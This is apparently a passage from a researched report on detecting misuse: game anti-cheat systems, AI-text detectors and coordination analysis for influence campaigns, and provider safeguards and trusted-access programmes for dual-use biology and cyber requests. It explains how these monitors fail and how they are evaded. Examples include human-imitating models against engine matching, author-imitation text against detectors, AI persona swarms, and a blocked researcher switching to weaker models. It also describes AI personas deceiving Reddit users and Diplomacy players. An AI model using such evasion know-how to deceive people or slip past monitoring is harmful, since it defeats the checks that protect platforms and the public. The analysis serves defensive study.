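Activision combines these methods in Call of Duty. Its March *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) reported more than 228,000 bans since the release of Black Ops 6, then the latest game in the series. One of the company's models flags suspicious play in recordings, and people check its findings before Activision acts. Meanwhile, suspects can keep playing in a separate pool, which harms an innocent player less than a ban would. This pool held less than 0.15% of players.

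Player reports were a poor guide to cheating in Call of Duty: Warzone. Over 60% of cheating reports accused people on consoles, where Activision had detected very little cheating. Players may have suspected a wallhack when the game had legitimately revealed their position to an opponent. Activision responded by showing defeated players more of what their opponent had known.

Some automated bans have been wrong. Dot Esports' *Not even CoD pros are safe from Ricochet* reports that thousands of people said they had been banned during early access to Black Ops 6, and that a few professionals were falsely banned. In a separate incident, Activision admitted that a "workaround" had gotten a small number of innocent players banned, and it restored their accounts. According to PC Gamer's *Activision says it fixed a 'workaround' in Call of Duty anti-cheat*, a cheat maker claimed that typing two words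 into the chat could get anyone banned. If the claim is true, an attacker could plant the evidence that triggers a ban.

Like AI providers, game operators keep their detection methods secret, which makes a ban harder to contest. The law firm Fenwick expects more legal disputes as players lose accounts containing items they have spent years and large sums collecting. A player who receives a recording and a list of suspicious moments could at least offer another explanation. Activision says it reverses bans that its own checks show were unjustified, but it doesn't say what share of its bans are wrongful.

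After testing its next game in October 2025, Activision announced that nearly 99% of matches had been free of cheats and that it typically caught cheats within three matches, according to PC Gamer. But an operator can count only the cheats it finds, so the true share of clean matches may be lower.

### How far should anti-cheat software look?

Software on a player's computer can find cheating programs that recordings don't reveal. RICOCHET includes a kernel-mode driver, which has the same access as the core of the operating system. PC Gamer's *Team Ricochet is combating cheaters in Call of Duty* points out that this lets Activision read anything in the computer's memory, which could include private messages and passwords. Having this access doesn't mean Activision uses it that way, but players have to trust the company and the security of its software.

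The main argument for giving anti-cheat software privileged access to a player's computer is that cheating programs can have the same access and may use it to hide from or tamper with less privileged software. The player can't alter detectors that run on the operator's servers, and these detectors need only a record of the game. But a careful cheat may leave too little evidence in that record to be detected.

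A newer check, called remote attestation, tests whether someone has tampered with the computer. Activision's September *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) describes how it uses two Windows security features. Secure Boot blocks untrusted software when the computer starts, and a security chip called a TPM records what was loaded. Microsoft's systems then confirm the result independently.

Attestation doesn't require anyone to search a player's files, but Activision uses it in addition to its other protections. It also shuts out players whose computers lack the necessary features, and it can't detect help from a second device. Intrusive checks are easier to justify in a tournament with prize money than in a casual match, where recordings and a separate pool for suspected cheaters may be enough.

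### AI that plays like a person

Engine matching works because ordinary chess engines play differently from people. Researchers have also built models that predict human moves, such as Maia-2, one of several cited in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026). These models have good uses, including giving learners a realistic opponent, but they could make cheating harder to detect.

Suppose a player rated 1500 secretly used a model that imitates someone rated 2400. Based on Regan's figures, we would expect about 41% of an honest 1500 player's moves to match the engine, and about 55% of the model's. Over 300 moves, that difference gives a z-score of about 4.9, well above the online threshold. But if the model had played on the account from the beginning, the account's rating would have risen to about 2400 and its moves would look normal for that rating. The operator would then have to rely on timing,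 device checks or a supervised game.

AI can also imitate people in conversation. In 2022 Meta revealed that its program Cicero had played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray one another. Cicero exchanged messages with 82 people who did not know it was an AI, and it finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. One person voiced a suspicion after a game, but the other players did not identify Cicero as an AI. It was a research project, and its opponents had little reason to look for a machine. Still, its success shows that good play and plausible conversation are not reliable evidence that a player is human.

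### What other fields can learn from games

Games give investigators unusually complete records. In chess, anyone who has the moves of a game can repeat an analysis of it, and FIDE can investigate an online game for up to a year after the tournament and an over-the-board game for up to five years. Investigators can therefore run a better detector on old games and catch cheats that an earlier one missed. An AI provider that deletes conversations after 30 days can't recheck them once they are gone.

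Chess also has a standard of play that a computer can calculate. Regan can estimate how often an honest player would choose each move because engines can evaluate every position and millions of rated games show what people play. Banks and network defenders can compare people with their past behaviour, but they have no agreed best action from which to calculate how an honest customer would spend her savings or how often an honest employee would copy 40,000 emails.

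## How can AI-run influence campaigns be found in news feeds?

Watchdogs looking for covert influence campaigns on social networks can test whether AI made a text or image, check whether supposedly unconnected accounts are acting together, and find out who owns the websites those accounts promote. They rely on this evidence because they have no benchmark for what honest users would post.

### Did AI make it?

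Commercial detectors are now good at recognising long passages of AI text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages, all from before 2022, came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which now have successors, wrote the AI passages from either a short prompt or instructions to imitate a particular author.

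| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, short prompt | AI passages missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

A detector that made no errors in 495 passages did well, but its actual false positive rate could still be about 0.6%. If people wrote a million long posts a day on a platform, that rate would produce 6,000 false alarms a day. Results also depend on the type of writing. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were fiction, and all three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing.

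A detector's false positive rate also depends on its settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely flagged essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and counted "mixed" ones as AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

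Most posts in a news feed are far shorter than 500 words. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested 14 detector configurations on short posts about disasters, which an open-weight model had written using facts from real posts. The chance that a detector would score a random AI post higher than a random human one ranged from 40% to 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. With thresholds set to keep false alarms low, the best configuration caught only 3.6% of the AI posts.

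Training another detector on disaster posts raised its score to 82%. But a simple classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length and punctuation, reached 78% on one of the comparisons, so quirks of the dataset may account for much of the improvement. The commercial detectors in Epoch AI's study might do better, but Zhou and Zhan didn't test them.

An imperfect detector can still help estimate how much of a large collection of text is AI-written. If s is the share of AI texts it flags and f is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, then:

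true AI share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

For example, if a detector catches 85% of AI-written posts (s), wrongly flags 4% of human-written ones (f), and flags 12% of all posts, then AI wrote about 10% of all posts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) corrects for both kinds of error with a fuller statistical model, and notes that some earlier studies corrected for only one or neither.

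AI companies can make detection easier by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups, and the model slightly favours one group. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. If they make up 65% of a 500-word article, instead of the 50% expected in unmarked text, the z-score is about 6.7, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. The same 65% in a 30-word post gives a z-score of only about 1.6, which roughly one unmarked post in 20 would reach.

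A camera or AI tool can attach a signed credential to an image or video, which records the file's origin and reveals tampering. Zhou and Zhan point out that watermarks and credentials work only if AI companies or platforms cooperate, and that editing can weaken them. A missing watermark proves little, because the author may be a person or a model that doesn't add one.

Even a perfect detector of AI text couldn't identify propaganda. As Zhou and Zhan observe, a person can post a false rumour, an AI system can accurately repeat an official warning, and a disaster victim may use a language model to correct their grammar. A platform that removed all AI text could delete the victim's post and leave the rumour.

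Deceptive accounts can also use genuine material. In February 2026 OpenAI described pro-Russian articles on African news sites credited to a "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian research records, and his photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Checking his qualifications was more useful than running an image detector, which might well have correctly classified the photograph as real.

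### Do the accounts act together?

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts acting together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, explain that detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. A typical search works like this:

1. Link each account to the web addresses, hashtags, images and phrases it posts, and record the times.
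2. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is. One simple measure divides the number of items they share by the square root of the product of their totals, so two accounts that each posted 20 links, 15 of them the same, score 0.75. Rare links and posts close together in time can count for more. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that Clio uses to compare summaries, can match claims made in different words.
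3. Keep only the pairs whose similarity chance would rarely produce.
4. Find clusters of accounts with many of these strong links between them.
5. Have a person review each cluster and look for an innocent explanation.

The comparison with chance has to be strict because there are so many pairs of accounts. Suppose 10,000 accounts each post 20 links, picked at random from a pool of 10,000. Two accounts would share only 0.04 links on average, but there are about 50 million pairs, so about 380 pairs would share three or more links by chance. Requiring five shared links would almost certainly remove all of these coincidences. Real people don't choose links at random, so a good comparison also allows for popular links and shared interests.

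Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes coordination that would be hard to see in any single account. Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, found more than 50 fake personas on X that targeted elections in the United States, Israel and France. It attributes them to Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation. Each persona posted just once, but the operators created all of them on 6 and 7 September 2026 and had them post in synchronised bursts.

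More than 1,000 other accounts, most of them created on 5 October, then spread these posts. Each was active only about once every 14 minutes, but together they produced about 80 reposts a minute. The reposts had no text of their own, so an AI-text detector could not have flagged them. The timing of the reposts and the accounts' creation dates were much better evidence.

### Fans, campaigners and news agencies

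Many honest groups would also show up as clusters. Fans may all post a singer's name in the same minute to make it trend, and local newspapers may publish the same news agency report within minutes of each other. A reviewer therefore has to find out whether the participants are hiding their connection.

| Group | What looks suspicious | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fan group | Hundreds of accounts use one hashtag at once | A public call to take part; members' older posts on other subjects |
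| Campaign supporters | Thousands send a politician the same message | A named organisation that published the template |
| Newspapers using agency copy | Near-identical articles appear within minutes | A credit to the agency; real editors and reporters |
| Covert network | Any of the above | Accounts created in bulk; invented authors; a hidden common owner |

These checks can leave some cases unresolved. New supporters often join a protest movement at the same time, so their accounts may be as new as those in a covert network. A campaign may also mix paid supporters with volunteers. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts, and expect operators to train AI personas to imitate it.

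The public can be too quick to assume that political opponents are bots. In *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, the social media analysis company Graphika examined viral claims that strikes on data centres owned by Yandex, a Russian internet company, had silenced Russian bots. The claims involved Germany's AfD, the American MAGA movement and Reform UK, but Graphika found no notable decline in activity.

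### Who owns the sites?

Investigators can check who manages an outlet's social media pages, in addition to the shared servers and domain registrations described earlier. OpenAI's February report describes Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets and defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. One page gave an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook's transparency information listed its managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. In a separate campaign, a page called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators had acquired it.

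Exiled journalists also run news sites from abroad, so foreign managers aren't proof of deception. Attribution usually needs several clues. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, linked a network of fake news sites called CopyCop to Russian influence operations because some of its servers were in Russia, known Russian operations spread its articles, and it used similar methods to theirs. John Mark Dougan, an American who said he owned the sites, denied that they were part of a Russian operation. Sharing articles is weak evidence by itself, because propagandists may promote sites they don't control.

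Exposing a network may not stop it, because new sites are cheap to set up. CopyCop added about 300 sites the year after Recorded Future reported on it, according to *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* (Apostol, 2025).

Checking who owns a site can also reveal a campaign that other methods would miss. An investigation in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, started with two known sites and found six more in what appeared to be a Pentagon influence operation, though the attribution was uncertain. Coordination detectors and fact-checkers would have found little, because the network didn't seem to use fake personas or bot farms for promotion and much of its content appeared factually supportable.

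### Seventy newsrooms and one advertising agency

These kinds of evidence appeared together in GTG-54002, a network of about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, partly through the sites' shared hosting. The operators registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, invented journalists for the sites, and paired each site with an X account. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the articles and promoted them.

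Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real newspapers. In every prompt, the operators required the same output format, exact length limits and three or four links to other pages on the site. These requirements let them publish automatically and helped the sites rank higher in search results. The network published at least 8,913 articles, or roughly 127 per site, in about 20 languages for audiences on six continents.

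The network repeatedly changed the politics of the articles it rewrote, which goes beyond the normal request to fit an article to a publication's style. It slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context.

On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for each region. Newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency might also publish similar articles at the same time, but these sites claimed to be independent newsrooms and their reporters didn't exist.

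Anthropic says it found the account through its ongoing investigations into influence operations in the region. It also says it stopped the network early, but its report covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards. The network therefore probably ran for at least 11 weeks after the near-identical articles appeared.

The articles supported different political sides in different countries, so their opinions didn't point to a single sponsor. Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling influence to whoever paid. The 318 articles about the DRC usually favoured its government, which suggests a customer with a stake in the conflict, but Anthropic couldn't identify any customers and found no evidence that a government was directing the network. Despite the network's size, most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible response from real readers.

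### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested, without telling users, whether AI comments could pass unnoticed on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to commenters who change their mind.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply, according to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). One used only the post. Another also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from their earlier posts and comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts and a language model chose the best. A team member checked each reply for harmful content.

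Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers commented on 1,061 posts. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments. The researchers analysed 478 posts after excluding deleted ones. Personalised AI replies received deltas, which users award to comments that change their view, 18% of the time. Generic AI replies received them 17% of the time and those in the community's style 9%, compared with 3% for direct replies by people.

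These figures probably overstate AI's advantage. The human average included careless replies, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, and the researchers excluded more than half of the posts. A delta also doesn't prove a lasting change of opinion.

The researchers report that no user raised a concern about AI during those four months, though some may have suspected it privately. According to iAfrica, the moderators learned about the experiment only after it ended. Looking for accounts that push the same message might not have exposed it, because the comments argued against whatever each user believed.

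The main ethical objection was that users had not consented. *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, from 404 Media, reports that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to iAfrica, the researchers falsely told the models in their instructions that users had given informed consent.

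The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had warned the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions weren't legally binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study, although the lead researcher received a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers argued that their findings could help platforms defend themselves, while the moderators feared that publication would encourage similar experiments. The researchers decided not to publish.

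### Swarms of AI personas

A larger campaign might use thousands of AI personas that each have their own character and plan together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call this a malicious AI swarm, which they define as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

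A swarm of AI-run personas could evade detectors that look for similar accounts, because each persona would have its own style and posting habits. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits. They also want platforms to offer users optional labels for posts that probably come from a swarm. They argue that platforms would not have to decide what is true if they judged behaviour instead of opinions. However, wrongly labelling posts from a genuine protest could discredit it.

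*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) repeated the warning in October but found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. The paper distinguishes swarms from people using AI to write content and from centrally managed networks of fake personas. GTG-54002 looks more like a centrally managed network because it used fixed prompts and automated publishing.

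Campaigns that combine people and AI will probably appear first. People can contribute local knowledge, trusted accounts and strategy, while AI provides translation and large amounts of varied text. One state-backed campaign published more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment.

Influence campaigns show signs of greater automation. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article about a New York Times report, describes groups linked to Iran, China and Israel that used AI agents to create accounts, post and coordinate with limited human input. The article doesn't establish that the agents adapted their strategy together, as a swarm would. Iran and China used open-source AI systems, according to the article, so AI providers may have had no logs of the activity.

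### How many people do the campaigns reach?

Anthropic and OpenAI use the Breakout Scale, which runs from One to Six, to rate how far a campaign's material spreads. Category One campaigns stay on one platform without breaking out, while Category Four includes campaigns that reach mainstream media.

| Campaign | Category | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised | One | Most posts drew little or no response |
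| GTG-54002 | Two | Its own sites and X accounts, with little response from real readers |
| Rudnev campaign in Argentina | Low end of Four | Few reactions on Facebook, but regional news sites carried some articles |
| Radio Lengo Songo, the Central African station described earlier | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, with material also carried by local outlets |

The scale measures where material spread, not whether it persuaded anyone. Anthropic found that most campaigns in its September report attracted little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media with existing audiences. But Anthropic stopped some campaigns before they could build an audience, so its cases may understate what a campaign could achieve without intervention.

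A post's reach seems to depend less on whether AI wrote it than on who posts it. OpenAI's February report describes a Russia-linked user who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on different X accounts. One received over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views from an account with 827 followers.

View counts can mislead as well. In a campaign called Sneer Review, OpenAI found tweets with around 10,000 views each and two TikTok videos with a combined 25,000 likes, but the network had written many of the comments. In the Malaysian election campaign that Anthropic exposed, the operators' dashboards showed millions of views, but the operators could also use them to request artificial views. Anthropic couldn't verify the figures.

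Even when real people see a campaign's posts, their opinions may not change. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite research that detected no effect on opinions or voter turnout from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign and found that only 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They note that the campaign may also have aimed to spread distrust, and argue that AI could remove the cost and speed limits of human-run campaigns. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

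Counting likes and page views would miss any influence that fake articles have on people who never visit the site. Alethea found that Google had indexed Doppelgänger's fake articles and warned that AI chatbots might cite them in answers about the elections.

### What outsiders can still see

Researchers can still collect a lot of evidence from public pages. On X, Alethea could examine accounts' creation dates, posting times and reposts, and OpenAI could compare follower and view counts. Some Facebook pages list their managers' locations and previous names. For websites, domain records and archived copies can help show when a site appeared and how it changed.

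Public pages usually don't show the devices, internet addresses, phone numbers or payments behind an account, which could reveal much more directly that the same operator controls several accounts. They also don't list everyone who saw a post. Under EU law, approved researchers can request some non-public data from the largest platforms.

Public evidence can also disappear quickly. Alethea estimated that Doppelgänger's accounts made at least 150,000 reposts between 7 and 9 October. By 10 October only about 38,000 were still visible on the original posts, because X had suspended the accounts that made the rest. The suspensions limited the campaign's spread, but researchers who hadn't already saved the reposts could no longer study most of them.

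## Can malicious use be told from normal use when each request looks innocent?

If an honest user and a malicious one send a provider the same words, a classifier that reads only those words can't tell the two apart. The argument has three steps:

1. The classifier's score depends only on the text it reads.
2. Two users who send the same text therefore get the same score.
3. Whatever threshold the provider chooses, it will block both users or neither.

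A larger model or more training examples would not help, because the text doesn't contain the information that separates the two users. The classifier can still learn that some requests are more likely to come from malicious users, but it gives everyone who sends the same request the same score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 vaccine researchers and one weapon-maker ask the same question. Even a perfect classifier could only put the odds that a sender is malicious at 1 to 10,000. The system must block all of them or none, and by the threshold rule given earlier, blocking makes sense if a miss does more than 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong block.

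OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the everyday example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a programmer who wants to fix a product or an attacker who wants to break into one.

Four kinds of information from outside the request could help distinguish malicious use from normal use: the account's history, the user's identity, the institution behind the work, and the destination of the result. Suppose that half of weapon-makers, but only one in 1,000 vaccine researchers, have also asked for help hiding who will receive a shipment. Finding that request in the account's history would multiply the odds that the user is a weapon-maker by 500, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20. That would justify a closer look, though it wouldn't prove malicious use.

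Where an AI system's output goes can matter even when the provider knows nothing about the user. For example, a genetic design remains text until somebody orders the DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats the companies that make DNA to order as a separate control point, where staff can verify the customer, screen the sequence and compare it with other orders. It also warns that this screening misses some orders.

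The argument applies only to requests that honest people also send, and many criminals send openly malicious ones. When an Iranian group used Claude to build spyware, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that a user isn't very sophisticated, so the easiest requests to catch may come from less capable offenders.

### The same research for medicine and for weapons

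Helpful and harmful requests overlap more in biology than in most fields. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying snake venom. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines.

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could also have supported weapons development. It withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries.

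| Research | Response of Anthropic's safeguards | Grounds for concern outside the request |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | Blocked | A military institute would host the work |
| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Blocked on stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones | Hidden location and an anonymous email address |
| Grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox | Allowed | Access through a reseller with more than a dozen customers |
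| Collection of animal venoms, for new painkillers and other drugs | Mostly allowed | State support, and outside concerns about such toxin research in that country |
| Redesign of toxins, mostly for medical purposes | Mostly allowed | Instructions to keep progress reports vague |

The two grant applications show how small the difference between a blocked request and an allowed one can be. The classifier blocked the first because it proposed giving a virus new properties. The other proposed weakening a virus by removing a gene, so Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour. Yet Anthropic says understanding such genes is equally useful for weakening a virus and for strengthening one.

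The classifier was working as designed when it allowed the venom and toxin projects. Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, but these projects concerned new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

The grounds for concern are also consistent with harmless research, which weakens them as evidence. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so any scientist there has to hide their location to use it. Vague progress reports could conceal a weapons programme or protect an unpublished discovery from competitors. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, so none of the five cases is a confirmed malicious deployment. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, which it could establish without knowing what the scientists intended.

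Even if users explain their motives honestly, a monitor might still miss malicious use, because they may not know what their work is for. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. If one of those who believed this had used an AI system, even a monitor that knew their motives would have found no intention to build a weapon, because that intention lay with managers who made none of the requests.

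Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic did not say how many. A rule that treated a link to these institutions as proof of malice would therefore have been wrong about most of the projects.

From these cases Anthropic concluded that it can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use fields, and that in those fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". The identical-request argument supports this only for requests that both legitimate and malicious users make. For other requests a classifier can do both, by blocking one that only a weapon-maker would need and allowing a patient's question about a blood test.

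Instead of blocking a request or answering it fully, a provider can give everyone a weaker answer. Fable models pass professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus models. According to Anthropic, the weakest models gave mainly clerical help in the bird flu case. But a weaker model may still be quite useful: Opus 5 drafted the grant application in an hour. Every researcher with a good reason to ask also gets a worse answer.

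### Reading the whole account

Judging requests one at a time is less effective when someone splits a harmful task across sessions, accounts or models. Each part may be something honest users often ask for, and the harmful purpose appears only when someone puts the parts together.

Another of Anthropic's cases shows how much reviewing a whole account can add. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and prepare tender documents. Anthropic calls these requests "individually mundane", and thousands of purchasing departments send similar ones. The same account also contained briefings to the manager's director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Comparing the briefings with the supplier emails would have given a monitor something close to a written admission that the emails were part of an effort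 to evade those controls.

An account can show no sign of malicious use even when its owners are using another account maliciously. A Russian team that used Claude to develop software for attack drones had nine accounts, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Someone still had to examine those eight to find that out.

The main drawback of this method is that most of the people whose writing a provider keeps and analyses will be innocent. Anthropic's 30-day search covered the unpublished plans of scientists whose work turned out to be ordinary. Those plans may be more sensitive to a researcher than a name or an address, because a rival who saw them could publish first.

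Anthropic sees a public benefit in this visibility because, it writes, researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" useful for defence against biological threats. It shared findings from the chikungunya case with governments and other AI companies. Such sharing may well be justified for dangerous research on viruses, but it also means that a scientist who asks for help with a grant application may be informing a foreign government about their laboratory. That is a good reason to limit such searches to the most serious harms.

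Zero data retention defeats this kind of review, and the platform in the chikungunya case used it to hide the researchers' conversations.

### How trusted access works

Malicious and normal users can send identical requests, so AI companies have responded by collecting more information about the user before answering. Under trusted access, people or organisations that pass certain checks get a model with fewer restrictions.

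OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme in February 2026. Individuals can apply by proving their identity, including with a government document, and companies can apply for their teams. OpenAI later added tiers for people who provide more evidence that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The ordinary trusted tier covers most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking fixes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for penetration testing and other work that may be refused in the ordinary tier.

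Approved users still aren't allowed to steal data, deploy malware or test systems without permission. They also have to protect their accounts, because a stolen account would give a criminal the same privileges. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September individual members have had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device. Anyone who doesn't do so goes back to the standard level of access.

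The biology programme is stricter. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, which must prove their identity and describe research consistent with their mission. They must also confirm that they have controls against misuse by their staff, name a person responsible for monitoring access, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI has a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life-sciences model.

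Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program give approved users access to Mythos models, which are the same as the corresponding Fable models but have looser safeguards in the approved field. In September, only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic, in partnership with the US government, had enrolled the first life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for the November model, invites applications from security teams and life scientists. Monitoring continues after approval, because the 30-day storage rule still applies by default.

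### Who is shut out?

A retired virologist, a doctoral student between posts or a three-person start-up may have good reasons for asking but be unable to name someone to oversee insider threats, as a large drug company easily can. On OpenAI's forum, the user who started the thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* complained that trusted access seemed to be available only in the United States, or hard for individuals to obtain. This is one person's impression, but the difficulty for individuals is consistent with OpenAI's rule that only organisations may apply.

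Verifying users for one purpose may not give them access for another. In August 2026 Anthropic offered a discounted plan to research groups whose leader it had verified as a principal investigator (the head of a laboratory or an equivalent). Biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

People outside the programmes lose access to whatever the classifiers block. The blogger Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, objected that safeguards as broad as Fable 5's original ones would stop people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. Anthropic's August changes addressed much of that complaint, but the safeguards still block professional research. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested whether safeguards on biology assistants could restrict risky requests while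 sparing similar harmless ones, but could not confirm that they did. The upper limits of its estimates were consistent with the safeguards burdening 41% to 52% of the matched harmless requests.

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that platforms publish defensible criteria for legitimacy and apply them consistently. Rejected applicants could then at least find out which requirement they had failed. But published criteria would also help impostors prepare their applications, so a platform would need to check the supporting evidence as well as the form.

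### Identity is not intent

A government document can confirm who a person is and an employer can confirm where they work, but neither can show what the person will do with an answer. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic considered a credible institutional setting. Checking their affiliation might have confirmed that they were a scientist at a real laboratory, but the concern was about what that laboratory might do.

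Reputation can also fail to separate malicious users from legitimate ones. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies he had also broken into. If the claim is true, that record might have helped him pass a verification programme for security researchers.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), which discusses software that acts for people, argues that a check can only estimate what a user wants, because there is no definitive record of intent to compare the estimate with. It criticises the name of "Verifiable Intent", a standard from Mastercard and Google, for hiding this uncertainty. The paper is about checking whether an agent's action matches its user's wishes, which is arguably easier than detecting malicious use, since that user usually has no reason to lie.

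Verifying users can still lower the odds that an approved user is malicious. In the earlier example of 10,000 vaccine researchers and one weapon-maker, if 90% of the researchers pass the checks but the weapon-maker has only a 10% chance of passing, the odds among approved users would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 90,000. The checks would also reject 1,000 honest researchers. These numbers are invented, and no company has published the real ones. A malicious state laboratory with genuine staff and documents might pass as often as an honest laboratory.

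A verified name also makes a ban harder to escape. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator returned within days and later used subscriptions registered to new identities. An approved organisation that loses its access can't take on a new identity as easily, and its managers have signed a contract that makes them answerable for misuse. Trusted access therefore seems more useful for holding people responsible than for working out what they intend.

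### Should a watchdog judge effects instead?

Monitors can avoid some of these difficulties by judging what an action does or could do instead of guessing at the user's motives. There is a strong case that this is fairer, because the same rule applies to everyone, whatever their nationality or employer, and an accused user can dispute a fact about an action more easily than a theory about their character. The EU's rules on misleading market orders already work this way.

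*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes aiming controls mainly at dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than restricting whole fields of science. Its proposals include human approval for high-risk experiments, limits on what an AI system may buy or synthesise, and screening by the companies that supply materials. It also proposes tying access to verified users and purposes, which still requires judgements about people.

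*BioTIER* (2026) proposes a way to combine the two approaches. A provider would refuse the most sensitive biological content to nearly everyone, allow a second category for verified scientists under institutional oversight, and leave the rest open to all. However, the paper's review of the field in July found that nobody had yet systematically deployed such verification for AI and biology.

Judging by effects has two serious problems. First, the harm may come too late to be a useful signal, especially when it is irreversible, as with the release of a virus. Second, an answer's effect often depends on who uses it and how, as the flirtatious messages in the dating-app network showed. Predicting the effect therefore requires answering the same questions about identity and purpose.

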